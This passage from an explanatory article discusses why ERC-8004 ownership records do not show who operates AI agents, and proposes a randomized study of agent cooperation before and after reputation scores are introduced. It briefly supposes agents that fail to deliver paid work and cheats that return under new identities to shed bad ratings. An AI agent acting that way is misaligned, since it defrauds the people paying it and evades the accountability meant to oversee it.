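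ERC-8004 doesn't tie agents to verified operators, and its ownership records don't reliably show who operates an agent. Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of accounts on Ethereum owned 58.5% of the agents there, but some large accounts only register agents for others. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Anyone who held the registering account responsible for an agent's behavior would often blame the wrong party.

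### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures total cooperation among AI agents in the field before and after a reputation system is introduced. Xiong and colleagues measured the feedback, and Chard and colleagues tested a way to score it. Gatta and colleagues' result is theoretical. The eBay studies do cover a rule change, but the traders were people who already had ratings.

Blockchain payments could supply part of such a measurement. They record that somebody paid, but the work usually happens off the blockchain, so they don't show whether the agent delivered what it promised. Researchers would need to check a random sample of jobs independently, including jobs by agents without ratings. They would also have to count successful jobs by operator, so that a cheat returning under a new name wasn't mistaken for one agent leaving and another joining. If scores were introduced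 for some randomly chosen groups of operators before others, researchers would have the comparison that eBay's site-wide change lacked, as long as the groups seldom traded with each other.
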